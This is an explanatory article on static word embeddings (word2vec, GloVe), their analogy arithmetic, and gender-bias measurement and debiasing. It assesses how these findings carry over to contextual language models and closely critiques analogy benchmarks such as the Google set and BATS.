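# Word-vector findings on analogies and gender bias, and what became of them in language models

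## Word vectors and the models that replaced them

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers, usually between 50 and 1,000 of them, that represents a word. Training on a large body of text sets the numbers so that words with similar uses have similar lists. In the mid-2010s two free tools for making word vectors, word2vec from Google and GloVe from Stanford University, became standard in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Researchers soon found that they could add and subtract word vectors to complete analogies. They could also measure gender stereotypes as angles between vectors and try to remove those stereotypes. From 2018 onward, language models such as ELMo and BERT replaced word vectors, and it became unclear how many of the earlier findings still held.

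### From neighbouring words to numbers

The idea behind word vectors dates from the 1950s, when linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. In Firth's phrase, a word's meaning lies in "the company it keeps". *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a widely used textbook, illustrates this with the word *ongchoi*. Someone who doesn't know the word but reads that ongchoi is delicious sauteed with garlic and superb over rice will guess that it is a leafy green, because words like *spinach* and *chard* appear in similar contexts.

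A program can make the same inference by counting. It goes through a corpus with a window of, say, four words on either side of each word, and records how often every other word falls inside the window. Here are some of the counts that Jurafsky and Martin give for Wikipedia:

| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
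| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is already a vector. A full row would have one entry for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 words, and most entries would be zero.

Raw counts have an obvious defect, which is that common words occur near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, define it as

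PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

where p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur together and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of each word separately. The fraction compares how often the pair occurs with how often it would occur by chance.

Suppose the twenty counts in the table were the whole corpus. They add up to 11,716, of which *cherry* accounts for 486 and *pie* for 512. If the two words were unrelated, we would expect them together about 486 × 512 / 11,716 ≈ 21 times. The actual count is 442, which is 20.8 times as many, so the PMI (with natural logarithms) is about 3.0. *Information* and *data* occur together 3,982 times, nine times as often as *cherry* and *pie*, but both words are so frequent in this tiny corpus that we would expect 3,730 by chance. Their PMI is only 0.07. For *cherry* and *data*, we would expect 235 by chance and the actual count is 8, so the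 PMI is −3.4. A pair that never occurs together would have a PMI of minus infinity, so people often replace all negative values with zero (positive PMI, or PPMI).

### How word2vec and GloVe make short vectors

Rows with tens of thousands of entries are unwieldy, and word2vec produces much shorter ones by predicting words instead of counting them. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) used the skip-gram model, which is trained to predict the words within a few positions of each word in a text. Computing the exact probability of a neighbour requires a sum over the entire vocabulary, which can have a hundred thousand to ten million terms, for every prediction. They therefore used an easier task, negative sampling, in which the model is trained only to distinguish real neighbours from random words.

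Take the phrase "a tablespoon of apricot jam, a pinch", adapted from Jurafsky and Martin. With a window of two words, *apricot* has the neighbours *tablespoon*, *of*, *jam* and *a*. For the real pair (*apricot*, *jam*) the program also draws k random "noise" words, perhaps *Tolstoy* and *matrix* if k is 2. Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the target and one for when it is a neighbour. Write w for the target vector of *apricot*, c for the neighbour vector of *jam*, and n₁ to nₖ for the neighbour vectors of the noise words. Training then tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

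log σ(c · w) + log σ(−n₁ · w) + … + log σ(−nₖ · w)

The dot in c · w is the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated probability that the pair is real. The vectors start out random. Each training step moves *apricot* a little closer to *jam* and a little further from *Tolstoy* and *matrix*. The pull towards *jam* is proportional to 1 − σ(c · w), so a pair that already scores 0.99 hardly moves any more. Nobody needs the predictions themselves. At the end one usually keeps the target vectors and throws the rest away. (The dot products that come out of this turn out to approximate PMI minus a constant.)

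Word2vec also adjusts for word frequency in two ways. Mikolov and colleagues drew noise words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, which favours rare words slightly. In a vocabulary of two words with shares of 99% and 1%, the rare one would make up 3% of the draws. They also skipped many occurrences of very common words during training. Each occurrence of a word with frequency f is skipped with probability 1 − √(t/f), where t is around 10⁻⁵, so a word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences. Skipping these occurrences made training several times faster and improved the vectors for rare words. An optimised version of the program could process more than 100 billion words a day on a single machine.

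GloVe, short for Global Vectors, goes back to counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, started from the observation that ratios of probabilities are more informative than the probabilities themselves. In a corpus of six billion words, *solid* was 8.9 times as likely to appear near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* was about a twelfth as likely. For *water* and *fashion*, which don't help to tell ice from steam, the ratios were 1.36 and 0.96. A ratio becomes a difference once one takes logarithms, so they looked for vectors whose dot products match the logarithms of the counts. The objective, which training makes as small as possible, is

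J = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · cⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

with the sum running over all pairs of words i and j. Xᵢⱼ is the number of times word j occurs near word i, and wᵢ and cⱼ are again a target vector and a neighbour vector. The terms bᵢ and b̃ⱼ are adjustable constants, one for each word in each role, which absorb the effect of a word simply being common. The weight f(X) equals (X/100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and 1 for anything higher. A pair that occurs once therefore counts about 3% as much as a pair that occurs a hundred times, and a pair that never occurs has no weight at all. That last part gets rid of the logarithm of zero, and also of the 75–95% of the table that is empty. Pennington and colleagues used a window of ten words on each side, gave distant neighbours less weight, and took the sum of a word's two vectors as its final vector.

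Both methods yield a static word embedding, which gives each word one vector that is the same in every sentence. Both groups also put their finished vectors online, so a developer could download a table of hundreds of thousands of words and use the vectors as input to a system for another task. *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists question answering and machine translation among the uses.

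### Measuring and editing the vectors

The usual measure of how similar two words are is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

where |v| is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the lengths matters because frequent words have larger counts, and so longer count vectors, and would otherwise look similar to everything. If we use only the *pie*, *data* and *computer* columns of the table above, *digital* and *information* have a cosine of 0.996, while *cherry* and *information* have a cosine of 0.018.

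The offset between two words is the difference between their vectors. For example, *woman* − *man* is the step from the point for *man* to the point for *woman*, and one can take the same step from any other word.

Projection needs a direction, which we can write as a vector g of length 1. The dot product w · g is then a single number that measures how far w extends along g, and (w · g)g is the part of w that lies along g. To remove that part, subtract it:

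w′ = w − (w · g)g

Suppose w = (2, 1) and g = (0.6, 0.8). Then w · g = 2, the part of w along g is (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it leaves w′ = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of w′ with g is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so w′ has no component along g. The operation works the same way on 300-dimensional vectors, where it leaves the 299 dimensions perpendicular to g unchanged.

### From one vector per word to one per occurrence

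Static methods such as word2vec and GloVe give each word a single vector, wherever it appears. Devlin and Chang (2018) point out in *Open Sourcing BERT* that *bank* therefore has the same vector in "bank account" and "bank of the river". An English speaker can tell the two meanings apart from context.

ELMo was an early and influential way around this. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network as a language model, which estimates the probability of each word given other words in the text. One half of the network works from left to right and predicts the next word, while the other half works from right to left and predicts the previous one. Running a sentence through the network produces three layers of internal values for each word, which are used as its vectors. The lowest layer depends only on the word's spelling, but the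 two above it depend on the entire sentence, so *bank* gets different vectors in different sentences.

Systems that used ELMo still kept their tables of word vectors. Peters and colleagues froze the network, let each system learn its own weighted average of the three layers, and attached the result to the static vector that the system already used. This set new records on all six tasks they tried. On a well-known question-answering test, for example, their baseline system's score rose from 81.1 to 85.8.

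Researchers at Google went further in *BERT* (2018), training a model to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides at every layer. To adapt the model to a new task, a developer adds one output layer and continues training the whole network. The developer therefore starts from an entire network instead of a downloaded table of word vectors.

BERT and later large language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers developed in 2017. Jurafsky and Martin use the sentence "I walked along the pond, and noticed one of the trees along the bank" to explain how they work. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. The starting vector for *bank* contains no information from *pond*. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes a weighted sum of information from other tokens, with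 larger weights for the more relevant ones, and adds the result to the vector for *bank*. A small network then adjusts the vector further. After a few layers, the vector can carry information from *pond* that determines which meaning of *bank* applies.

A hidden state is the vector that a language model holds for one token at one layer. It is called a contextual representation because it changes with the sentence, whereas a static representation does not. Each occurrence of *bank* has one hidden state per layer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 126 layers, and each hidden state contains 16,384 numbers. Most chatbots use models that process text from left to right, so in "I accessed the bank account" the hidden states for *bank* can depend on "I accessed the" but not on *account*. In BERT they depend on both.

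In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) tested whether contextual models store just a few vectors per word, such as one for the financial *bank* and one for the river *bank*. He took the vectors of the same word in many different sentences from ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, an early left-to-right model from OpenAI, and calculated how much of their variation a single fixed direction could account for. After a correction for the fact that all vectors in these models point in broadly similar directions, the average was below 5% in every layer of all three models. The vectors varied more with context in the higher layers. Some of the most variable words were *the*, *of* and *to*, which hardly have multiple senses the way *bank* does, so the variation seems to come from the variety of contexts and not from a short list of meanings.

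The correction matters to anyone applying the old measurements to the new models. In the last layer of GPT-2, two words picked at random have a cosine close to 1. A cosine of 0.95 would indicate great similarity in a table whose vectors point evenly in all directions, but in that layer it might mean that two words are less alike than average.

To compare a language model with word2vec, researchers also have to decide which vector should represent a word. Ethayarajh used the main direction of variation across a word's occurrences. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) gave each model the word on its own and took the final hidden state, averaging across tokens if the word was split into several. These two methods may not give similar results.

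Transformer language models still use fixed vectors. Every one has an input table with one row per token, from which it takes its starting vectors. The row for *bank* is the same in every sentence, just as in word2vec. In Llama 3.1 405B, this table has about 128,000 rows and roughly 2.1 billion numbers, about half a percent of the model. The model also has an output table with a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. To predict the next token, it takes the dot product of the last hidden state with each of these vectors and converts the scores into probabilities. The original skip-gram model, before negative sampling simplified it, used the same formula with the target word's fixed vector in place of the hidden state. Designers often use the same numbers for both tables, which is called weight tying.

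Static vectors also survive outside language models. Stanford NLP, the group that maintains GloVe, trained new vectors in 2024. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) still devote a chapter to embeddings in the August 2026 release of their textbook, although PPMI is now in an appendix.

Three claims from the era of static word vectors are at issue. The first is that vector arithmetic solves analogies, so that adding the offset *woman* − *man* to *king* gives a vector whose nearest word is *queen*. The second is that the geometry of the vectors reveals social bias. On this view, one can estimate a gender direction from differences such as *he* − *she*, and the position of a word like *nurse* or *engineer* along that direction measures how strongly the vectors associate the occupation with women or men. The third is that projection can remove the bias. If the gender direction is a unit vector g, this method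 replaces the vector w of each word that ought to be neutral with w − (w · g)g.

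## Three views of what the word-vector results are worth

Researchers disagree about how much these three claims still matter. Some hold the artefact view, that the results are products of a faulty test and of a kind of system that developers no longer build. Others hold the precursor view, that the results are an early sign of how neural networks in general represent concepts. On the more pessimistic cautionary view, the lasting result is a failure, because researchers removed the gender direction and the vectors passed the bias test, but the gender information was still there.

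All three views are reconstructions from what researchers have written. No author has published any of them as a complete argument, and some authors hold parts of more than one.

### The artefact view

The argument has three premises.

1. The analogy test can return the expected word even when the vectors have no consistent offsets.
2. Geometric measures of bias don't tell us how a system built on the vectors will treat people.
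3. Developers have stopped building the systems that took a table of word vectors as their input.

If all this is right, the old results describe a test procedure and a superseded technology, and the way to check a current system for bias is to look at what it does.

The first premise goes back to Linzen (2016), who argued in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* that the test confuses the consistency of offsets with the closeness of words. *Screaming* is close to *scream* in any reasonable set of vectors, so a program that starts at *scream* and adds a small offset may land on *screaming* whichever way the offset points. The usual program also never returns any of the three words in the question. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) point out in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that this rule undermines the best-known examples of biased analogies. If we ask "man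 is to doctor as woman is to what?", the unbiased answer is arguably *doctor*, but the program can't give it, so an answer of *nurse* doesn't by itself show that the vectors are biased.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) support the second premise in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They call stereotyped analogies nice "party tricks" and see the real danger in systems that learn to associate one implicitly gendered word with another. They give the example of a résumé-screening program that never sees an applicant's gender but may still learn from past hiring decisions to favour men, because of the other words in their résumés.

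Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, make the point more systematically. They found no reliable correlation between intrinsic measures of bias, which are computed from the vectors, and extrinsic measures, which are taken from the behavior of systems that use them. The most common intrinsic measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how similar two sets of target words, such as career and family words, are to two sets of attribute words, such as male and female names. Researchers first used WEAT to show that word vectors reproduce associations that psychologists had found in people, and later to predict bias in applications, a change of purpose that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call "a somewhat muddy logical journey". They advise engineers to test each application for the harm it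 might do rather than rely on intrinsic measures.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) gives similar advice about current language models. It measured associations with prompts instead of vectors, and found that a model's tendency to link certain surnames with high status did not reliably predict how the model scored applicants with those surnames.

There is some tension between the second and third premises. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues worked with static vectors, so if findings about static vectors became obsolete with the technology, theirs did too. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) raises a similar objection, noting that the early studies used tasks very different from the decisions that people now hand to language models. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had anticipated this objection, writing that if the two kinds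 of measure don't correlate for simple vectors, more layers are unlikely to change that. They may have dismissed it too quickly. In their experiments, a separately trained network received the vectors and could ignore or amplify whatever was in them, whereas a language model computes its output from its own hidden states, so the link between geometry and behaviour could be tighter.

Not everyone who supplied a premise for this argument accepts its conclusion. Nissim and colleagues object to using analogies as evidence of human biases in word vectors, but they insist that the vectors do encode these biases and that the field should deal with them.

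### The precursor view

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, call the analogies in word vectors "the natural precursor" of the linear structure that researchers now report in large language models. Spelled out, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Many pairs of words that differ in the same respect, such as *king* and *queen* or *man* and *woman*, differ by roughly the same offset.
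2. The cause lies in the statistics of text, and not in some peculiarity of word2vec or GloVe.
3. Language models learn from text with the same statistics.
4. Inside language models, too, researchers find directions that correspond to concepts.

The conclusion is that word vectors gave researchers their first look at something that holds for learned representations in general.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third premises, since without a common cause the resemblance might be a coincidence. Korchinski and colleagues propose that a word is a bundle of attributes (feminine or masculine, royal or not) and that each attribute affects the neighbouring words independently of the others. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that training promotes linear structure in language models through the combination of next-token prediction and gradient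 descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's numbers step by step.

The fourth premise is known as the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) popularised in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. One of the paper's introductory examples is a gender direction in word embeddings. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalised the hypothesis in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They connected it to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's vectors, and to steering, which means adding or removing a direction in the hidden states while the model runs. Some recent authors take the continuity for granted. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) presents the *king* and *queen* example as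 "revealing a deeper principle", namely that operations on meaning can be linear.

The old claim and the new one are not identical, however. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes today's version as "different but related". The word-vector version concerned differences between pairs of words, while the current version treats each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large stock. The new version implies the old one in simple cases. Suppose that

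king = royal + male, queen = royal + female, man = male, woman = female

where each word on the right stands for a direction. Then king − man + woman = royal + female, which is *queen*. The reverse doesn't follow. A few dozen pairs with parallel offsets don't show that every representation breaks up into a sum like this.

In a more recent version of the view, parallel offsets are one case of a broader rule. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that word co-occurrence statistics also produce curved arrangements, such as a circle for the months of the year, in both word vectors and language models. Finding a curved representation therefore doesn't refute this version.

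*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a failed case isn't one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name the model, the place inside it, the feature and the data. Anyone who calls word vectors a precursor should give the same details about what they were a precursor of.

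### The cautionary view

The remaining view concerns the third claim, that projection can remove bias.

1. Projection debiasing sets the component of each supposedly neutral word along the gender direction to zero. By that measure it succeeds completely.
2. Words with the same stereotype still lie close together afterwards, and a classifier can still tell which words used to lean female and which male.
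3. A vector can therefore pass the test while the information remains.
4. This reasoning doesn't depend on anything special about word vectors, so it applies to any representation and to any test that looks in only one place.

What lasts, on this view, is a warning. Passing a bias test after removing a direction doesn't show that the information has gone.

A made-up example with two numbers per word shows how this can happen. Let the first number be the component along the gender direction:

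| | before | after |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−1.0, −0.9) | (0, −0.9) |
| receptionist | (−0.8, −1.0) | (0, −1.0) |
| engineer | (0.9, 1.0) | (0, 1.0) |
| captain | (1.0, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |

After the projection, all four words score exactly zero for gender. But the second number was correlated with the first, and its sign still separates the words perfectly, with *nurse* still next to *receptionist*. Gonen and Goldberg make the general point that the gender direction lets us measure a word's association with gender but "does not determine it".

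The finding led to a line of research called concept erasure, which aims to change representations so that nobody can predict a chosen property from them. Gonen and Goldberg co-wrote *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which presented an early method. It trains a classifier to find a gender direction, rather than relying on one chosen by hand, then removes that direction and repeats the process. Ravfogel and colleagues also defined success explicitly. A property is guarded against a class of classifiers if none of them can predict it better than by always guessing the most common answer. It is linearly guarded if this holds for all linear classifiers, though a more flexible classifier might still be able to recover it.

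The worry is still current. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, report that existing erasure methods remain vulnerable to nonlinear classifiers, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) raises the same problem with the guarantees of linear methods. One experiment in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still uses the old test case of removing gender from GloVe vectors.

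This view is probably the hardest of the three to overturn, because it is the most limited claim. A single case of surviving information is enough to show that passing the old test didn't prove the information had been removed. But the view leaves open whether any system uses what survives, which matters a great deal in practice. Gonen and Goldberg argued that a résumé classifier would have plenty of opportunity to use it, but having the opportunity doesn't mean that the classifier causes harm.

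The cautionary and artefact views are quite compatible. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, citing Gonen and Goldberg, avoided using projection to change the bias in their vectors because they expected it to change WEAT scores superficially and leave the applications unchanged.

### Six questions on which the views part

1. Is the arithmetic real? If the analogy test succeeds only because the right answers are nearby and the program excludes the wrong ones, that favours the artefact view. The precursor view needs offsets that really are more parallel for matched pairs, such as *France* and *Paris*, than for mismatched ones, such as *France* and *Beijing*. Both sides could be partly right. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separate the question of whether the test is flawed from the question of whether the regularities exist, and answer yes to both. The cautionary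 view can accept either answer, since it requires only that stereotyped words stay near one another.

2. What causes it? A cause in the details of word2vec and GloVe, or in the choice of test words, would support the artefact view. A cause in the statistics of text would support the precursor view, and *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) suggests that one rule based on those statistics may describe both word vectors and language models. A statistical cause might help the cautionary view as well. If thousands of words jointly hold a pattern in place, editing the vectors along a single direction is unlikely to get rid of it.

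3. Do language models share it? If parallel offsets turn up in hidden states, the precursor view gains. If they are absent, or appear only when researchers feed a model single words without a sentence, the artefact view does. Researchers have looked in several places: Mahajan and colleagues used isolated words, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) examines the hidden states of sentences, and Feucht, Wallace and Bau, in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, use components of a Llama model that specialise in copying. A yes in one of these places doesn't guarantee a yes in the others. The cautionary view doesn't depend on the answer.

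4. Does geometry predict behaviour? A no favours the artefact view, at least as far as bias is concerned. A yes would give the old bias measures back some of their value, and would make the leftovers that worry the cautionary view more dangerous. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) points to a complication. Earlier studies measured bias in the model and bias in the task with different metrics, so a missing correlation might reflect the mismatch. The precursor view could survive a no, because a concept can have a direction that a particular decision doesn't use.

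5. What does removal remove? Had the removal of one direction erased gender entirely, the cautionary view would be wrong and the simplest precursor view, with one direction per concept, would look very good. If a linear classifier can still find gender along many other directions, the cautionary view is right about the old method, but concepts may still be linear in a less tidy way. The worst outcome for a purely linear account would be information that survives the removal of every direction a linear classifier can use.

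6. Does removal change what a model does? Lee and colleagues warn against confusing two claims: that a probe can read a property from a hidden state, and that the model uses that property to produce its output. The precursor view would get its best evidence if removing a direction reliably changed the matching behaviour and little else. If behaviour stayed the same, the direction may have been readable but idle, much as the artefact view holds that bias scores were. A third possibility is that the change is partial or varies from prompt to prompt, perhaps because the model holds the same information elsewhere, and that would fit the cautionary view. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which traces the idea of concept directions back to word2vec, deals with this kind of inconsistency.

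## Whether vector arithmetic really solved analogies

The claim that vector arithmetic solves analogies goes back to two papers from 2013. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) tested word vectors on 8,000 questions about word forms, such as "*see* is to *saw* as *return* is to what?" The vectors came from a type of neural language model that predates word2vec. Adding and subtracting them produced the right word 39.6% of the time, while random guesses from the vocabulary of about 82,000 words would almost never have been right.

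*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the skip-gram model and a larger analogy test that became the standard.

### The Google test set

The larger test, usually called the Google analogy set, has 19,544 questions in 14 categories. Five categories (8,869 questions) are about meaning, such as capitals and currencies, and nine (10,675 questions) are about grammar and word formation, such as plurals and past tenses. Mikolov and colleagues wrote a list of word pairs for each category and combined the pairs into questions. For instance, they turned a list of 68 American cities and their states into about 2,500 questions like "*Chicago* is to *Illinois* as *Stockton* is to what?"

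Write such a question as "A is to B as C is to what?" and call the expected answer D. The program works out the offset B − A, adds it to C, and compares the result with every word in the vocabulary. Its answer is

the word x, other than A, B and C, for which cos(x, C − A + B) is largest

Levy and Goldberg named this method 3CosAdd in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations* (2014). Only the exact word D is correct, so a synonym counts as a mistake.

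Skip-gram vectors with 300 numbers per word, trained on 783 million words, answered 53.3% of the questions correctly. Vectors with 1,000 numbers per word, trained on six billion words, reached 65.6%. In the paper's examples, given *Japan* and *sushi*, the program returned *bratwurst* for Germany and *pizza* for the USA. Given *copper* and *Cu*, it returned *Au* for gold but *plutonium* for uranium.

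### Why the program may not answer "king"

The phrase "other than A, B and C" is easy to overlook, and the 2013 paper mentions the rule only in brackets. A made-up example with two numbers per word shows how much depends on it:

man = (1, 0), woman = (1, 0.4), king = (3, 0), queen = (3, 1.2), castle = (5, 0)

We can use ordinary distance instead of cosine to keep the arithmetic easy. *King* − *man* + *woman* is (3, 0.4), which is 0.4 from *king*, 0.8 from *queen* and about 2 from each of the other words. *King* is the nearest word, so the program returns *queen* only because the rule excludes *king*.

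The two offsets in this example are parallel, since *woman* − *man* is (0, 0.4) and *queen* − *king* is (0, 1.2). But the first offset is too short. Adding it to *king* moves 0.4 toward *queen*, and the result is closer to *queen* than to *king* only if the move is more than 0.6, half the distance between them.

With the rule in place, the direction of the step hardly matters either. If we go the wrong way and compute *king* + *man* − *woman*, we get (3, −0.4). *Queen* is now 1.6 away, but *castle* is still more than 2 away, so *queen* is again the answer.

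Real vectors behave much the same way. Linzen trained word2vec on Wikipedia and other web text and ran the Google questions without the rule. The program returned C, the equivalent of *king*, in 93% of cases and B in another 5%, so at most 2% of its answers were correct.

Excluding the question words from the possible answers is defensible. Nobody who understood the question would say that man is to woman as king is to king, and Linzen accepts that people would exclude those words too. He objects to what researchers inferred from the scores. If the program needs a rule to stop it from answering C, a correct answer is weaker evidence that the offset leads to D.

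### How far closeness alone gets

Linzen then measured how well a program could do with part of the question missing. These are the averages over the 14 categories for one of his sets of vectors:

| The program looks for the word nearest to | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| C − A + B (3CosAdd) | 60% |
| B + C, ignoring A | 31% |
| C, ignoring both A and B | 24% |

In the last row, the program uses no offset. It returns the nearest neighbour of C and is right about a quarter of the time.

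Plurals are the extreme case, since the nearest neighbour of a singular noun was its plural 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave the right answer 45% of the time. A high score on plurals therefore mainly shows that *banana* and *bananas* are close together. The nearest neighbour did poorly on superlatives, so the offset must have contributed something there. 3CosAdd beat these baselines in every category, though sometimes only slightly.

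The baselines can also change which vectors look best. Linzen compared vectors trained with windows of two, five and ten words on either side. Those with the two-word window had the lowest 3CosAdd score, 53%, but they also showed the most evidence of consistent offsets, because the nearest neighbour alone accounted for only 11 points of that score.

He also reversed the questions. If the offset from city to state is consistent, subtracting it should lead from state to city. Accuracy on American cities fell from 69% to 17%, perhaps because a state has many cities and no single offset can lead to all of them. But accuracy on well-known capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, even though each country has one capital.

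Levy and Goldberg had already found a way to see why closeness matters so much. If all the word vectors have length 1, choosing the word with the largest cos(x, C − A + B) is the same as choosing the word with the largest

cos(x, C) − cos(x, A) + cos(x, B)

In other words, the program looks for a word that resembles C and B but not A. One large similarity can decide the outcome. Take "*London* is to *England* as *Baghdad* is to what?" With the count-based PMI vectors that Levy and Goldberg used for comparison, the sums are

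Iraq: 0.206 − 0.038 + 0.049 = 0.217

Mosul: 0.244 − 0.031 + 0.031 = 0.244

The program answers *Mosul*, a large Iraqi city, because *Mosul* is closer to *Baghdad* than *Iraq* is. *Iraq* is closer to *England*, since both are countries, but this makes too little difference to change the answer. Levy and Goldberg therefore proposed 3CosMul, which multiplies the similarities to B and C and divides by the similarity to A. This gives small similarities more influence, and *Iraq* now scores 0.259 to *Mosul*'s 0.236. On the Google set, 3CosMul raised the score of word2vec vectors from 62.7% to 66.7% and that of the count-based vectors from 45.1% to 68.2%, so neural training isn't necessary for a good score.

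They also tried a method that relies on direction alone. The program looks for the word x whose offset from C, x − C, points most nearly in the same direction as B − A, no matter how far x is from C. With word2vec vectors, accuracy on the Google set dropped to 14.5%. One explanation is that many feminine words lie in roughly the right direction from *king*, so a program that doesn't have to stay nearby may pick one unrelated to royalty. On a different test, where the program only had to rank word pairs that people had already chosen as related, direction alone scored 44.8% and 3CosAdd scored 38.5%. So the offsets seem to contain some information, but not enough to find one word among hundreds of thousands.

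### A broader set of questions

The Google set is also lopsided. Two of its categories are about capitals and their countries, and together they make up 5,030 questions, more than a quarter of the total. The category for gender, which includes pairs like *brother* and *sister*, has just 506. Here is how Levy and Goldberg's word2vec vectors did in some of the categories, using 3CosMul:

| Category | Example | Questions | Accuracy |
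|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of the world | Astana : Kazakhstan | 4,524 | 77.6% |
| Cities and states | Chicago : Illinois | 2,467 | 57.0% |
| Nationalities | Switzerland : Swiss | 1,599 | 89.4% |
| Plural nouns | mouse : mice | 1,332 | 72.2% |
| Adverbs | apparent : apparently | 992 | 24.3% |
| Currencies | Angola : kwanza | 866 | 14.6% |
| Gender | brother : sister | 506 | 76.5% |

An average over such different categories depends heavily on how many questions each one happens to have. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a more balanced alternative, the Bigger Analogy Test Set or BATS. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, which gives about 98,000 questions. There are ten relations of each of four types:

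- inflection, or grammatical forms of a word (*student* : *students*)
- derivation, or words formed from other words (*home* : *homeless*)
- lexicographic relations, such as synonyms and opposites (*sofa* : *couch*)
- encyclopedic relations, such as capitals, animal sounds, and male and female terms (*actor* : *actress*)

BATS is more lenient than the Google set in that it accepts any of several correct answers. *Dog*, for example, is both a *mammal* and a *canine*. Even so, Gladkova and colleagues found that the same GloVe vectors scored 80.4% on the Google set and only 28.5% on BATS.

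Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, got a similar result with the publicly released GloVe vectors. GloVe's published score on the Google set was about 75%. On BATS, the released vectors scored 26.1%, or 6.0% when Rogers and colleagues allowed the question words as answers. With those words excluded, the vectors scored 59.5% on inflection, 26.3% on encyclopedic relations, 10.2% on lexicographic relations and 8.2% on derivation.

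In 2025, Mahajan and colleagues reran BATS to compare older vectors with those from language models, and GloVe scored 34.8%. The vectors probably hadn't improved. Mahajan and colleagues took their candidate answers from WordNet, a dictionary database, and GloVe had vectors for about 60,000 of those words, compared with a vocabulary of 301,949 words in Gladkova's experiment. As long as the right answers stay on the list, removing wrong candidates can raise the score but never lower it. The shorter list may well account for most of the difference, although the training text may have differed too.

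Rogers and colleagues also sorted the BATS questions by how close C and D were to each other. GloVe's accuracy was 1.3% when their cosine similarity was below 0.1, 17.3% when it was between 0.4 and 0.5, and 77.3% when it was between 0.7 and 0.8. If accuracy depends on closeness in this way, no set of vectors can do well on every relation, because a word has hundreds of relations to other words and those words can't all be its nearest neighbours.

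The offsets are a problem as well as closeness, because they vary between example pairs. Rogers and colleagues asked for the counterpart of *marry* using ten example pairs, all of the type *tell* : *retell*. Only *apply* : *reapply* led to *remarry*. The other nine produced *fiancée*, *betrothed*, *eloped*, *marries* or *marrying*. The distance from *marry* to *remarry* was the same each time, so the differences must come from the offsets.

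Some of these results make the vectors look worse than they are. The exclusion rule blocks some right answers, as it does with *doctor*. If *snow* is to *white* as *sugar* is to what, the program is not allowed to answer *white*. A low score also doesn't mean that the vectors lack the information. Another method, LRCos, trains a classifier on examples of the kind of word it needs, such as words for women, and then looks for a word of that kind close to C. It got 44.3% on BATS with the same GloVe vectors, and allowing the question words as answers made almost no difference. LRCos also did much better when C and D were close.

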